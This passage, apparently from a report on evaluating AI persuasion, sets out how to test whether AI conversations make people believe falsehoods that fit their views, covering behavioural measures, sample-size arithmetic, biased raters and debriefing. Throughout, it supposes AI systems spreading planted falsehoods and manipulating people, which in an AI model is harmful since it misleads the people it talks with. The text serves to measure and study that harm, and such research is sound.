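Belief is only one of the outcomes worth measuring. Evaluators should ask separately how likely the claim is and how certain people feel about their answer. They should also record what people do without being asked:

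- Participants would have a working search tool and a few spare minutes, but nobody would suggest that they use it. Whether they look up the study is a direct measure of their own scrutiny.
- A button for reporting problems would be visible throughout, to show who flags a falsehood.
- A simulated social media page would show who shares the report, without releasing it to the public.

Evaluators should ask participants which side they thought the message supported, because people who mistake the AI's position can be wrongly counted as moving against it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 19.3% of responses seemed to move against the AI's position, but the figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position that participants thought the AI had taken.

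Everyone who saw a falsehood would receive a correction before leaving, rate the claim again, and answer more questions two to four weeks later. As in the warehouse fire experiment, some of those questions should be indirect, such as why the clinic is crowded.

The group that saw no message shows what people would have believed without it. In the earlier example, the first audience started at 55 and ended at 62, so 7 of the 15 points seemed to last. If belief had drifted from 55 to 58 among similar people who saw nothing, only 4 of the 15 points, or 27%, would have lasted. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because, in earlier studies, people who discussed an unrelated subject with an AI hardly changed their beliefs. Leaving it out is reasonable over ten minutes but less safe over a month, when the subject may be in the news.

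These comparisons would test each part of the thesis:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do people believe falsehoods more readily when they fit? | Belief in false reports, congruent against contrarian |
| Does agreement weaken discrimination? | The gap between belief in true and false reports, for each kind of audience |
| Do people check less? | Searches for the study, congruent against contrarian |
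| Do corrections leave more behind? | Belief at the retest, compared with people who saw no message |
| Does AI make any of this worse? | Each difference above, for AI against static text |

Because everyone receives a correction, the design can't separate the correction's lasting effect from ordinary forgetting. To do that, researchers would have to leave some people uncorrected until the retest, which is defensible only if believing the falsehood for a few weeks would do no harm.

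It also tests only the belief route. To test the source route, evaluators would have to vary whether the report comes from a source the reader trusts. This would double the number of combinations, so a separate experiment would be more practical.

### Why it would take so many people

The simplest comparison in this design, between congruent and contrarian audiences, is no harder than any other comparison of two halves of a sample. The last question in the table is much harder to answer because it concerns an interaction, that is, whether one difference is larger than another.

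Suppose an AI conversation raises belief in a falsehood by 5 points more than a static text does. This difference is a main effect, meaning the overall effect of one factor. The interaction is how much larger the difference is for congruent falsehoods than for contrarian ones. It might plausibly be 2.5 points, half the main effect.

Let *N* be the number of people and *σ* the standard deviation of their answers. The main effect compares two groups of *N*/2, so its standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws off the estimate, is

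2*σ* / √*N*.

The interaction compares two differences between four groups of *N*/4. Smaller groups give noisier averages, and four of them contribute noise instead of two, so its standard error is

4*σ* / √*N*.

The effect is half as large and the noise is twice as large, so the effect is only a quarter as big relative to the noise. Noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many people.

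If the standard deviation is 25 points, an experiment needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, and about 12,500 for the interaction. That is more people than took part in all nine of DeepMind's studies combined. Testing whether AI makes people worse at telling true from false specifically on congruent claims takes even more people, because it compares differences between differences. Detecting a 2.5-point effect in that test would take about 50,000.

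Evaluators can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what they know about each person beforehand. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance and reduces the 12,500 to about 4,500. But if a fifth of participants don't return for the retest, evaluators have to recruit a quarter more at the start.

Having each person judge several claims also makes effects easier to detect. Wu and colleagues gave everyone 24 statements and calculated that 300 people would be enough to detect their main effects and an interaction. However, they assumed the interaction would be as large as one of the main effects. If it were half that size, they would have needed roughly four times as many people. Repetition is also less suitable for testing planted falsehoods, because participants may start checking everything after they see a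 few dubious studies.

A developer is unlikely to run an experiment of this size for every new model. It could instead screen each release with simulated conversations and occasionally run a large human study to check whether the screening predicts effects on people. In both, evaluators should choose in advance one or two statistical interactions to test, because if they test dozens, some will probably look real by chance.

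### Who judges the conversations?

Evaluators need people or software to decide which claims are false and which messages are manipulative. Like the Twitter volunteers and the journal reviewers, these judges may be less critical of claims they agree with.

Suppose raters judge conversations that promote the forged harm study. Raters who favour regulation call 15% of them manipulative, and raters who oppose it call 40% manipulative. A panel with four supporters for every opponent would report a rate of 20%, while a balanced panel would report 27.5%. Both numbers could be wrong, since supporters may miss manipulation and opponents may see it where there is none.

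Evaluators should record raters' politics, have raters from both sides judge every conversation, and report each side's results separately. They could also plant a few obvious errors, split equally between conversations that favour each side. If raters miss more errors when they agree with the conclusion, their other judgements probably need correcting for the same bias. The planted errors can also test an AI judge, which has no party membership to record but may still miss more errors on one side.

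Evaluators can best protect judgments about whether a claim is true by settling the answer before any rater sees the claim. An evaluator who invented the nickel study, for example, knows that it doesn't exist without asking a panel.

### Correcting people who liked the falsehood

Researchers who deceive participants normally debrief them afterwards by explaining the deception. In DeepMind's studies, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they had understood. Helen King of Google DeepMind writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the company is still working out how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

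The problem is worse for congruent falsehoods because a debriefing is a correction. If corrections work less well on falsehoods that people welcome, the participants researchers most want to study are also the most likely to leave with a false belief. Researchers can't assume that a debriefing that works on undecided people will work on these participants.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing their material carefully. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to expose manipulation by chatbots, warns researchers to choose tests that don't cause users long-term harm. A false claim about vaccines could lead someone to refuse one, while a false claim about an invented town is safer but has no existing beliefs about the town to fit. One compromise is to invent a study that is set in a fictional place but covers a subject people have real opinions about, such as pollution.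 The invented study might still make someone surer of their general view of pollution, so researchers should also ask about that view in the retest.

The debriefing should explain why the researchers invented the study and what real research has found, so that people have something to replace the falsehood with. The corrective conversation that Costello and colleagues used is a good model.

Researchers should check that the debriefing works before they run the full experiment. They could show the message to about a hundred firm believers, correct them, and continue only if their belief in the falsehood returns close to that of similar people who saw no message. Anyone who still believes the falsehood at the retest should get a second correction.

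Asking for consent can also make belief harder to measure. Kowal and colleagues mention a Reddit study that caused serious ethical concern by trying to persuade users without telling them. Researchers should at least tell participants that some of what they read may be inaccurate and that they will later learn which parts. That notice will also put participants on guard, as the warnings in earlier experiments did. If everyone receives it, the groups remain comparable, but the experiment will probably underestimate how much people believe when nothing has prompted them to doubt. This underestimate may be largest for contrarian falsehoods, if people apply the notice mainly to claims they already dislike.
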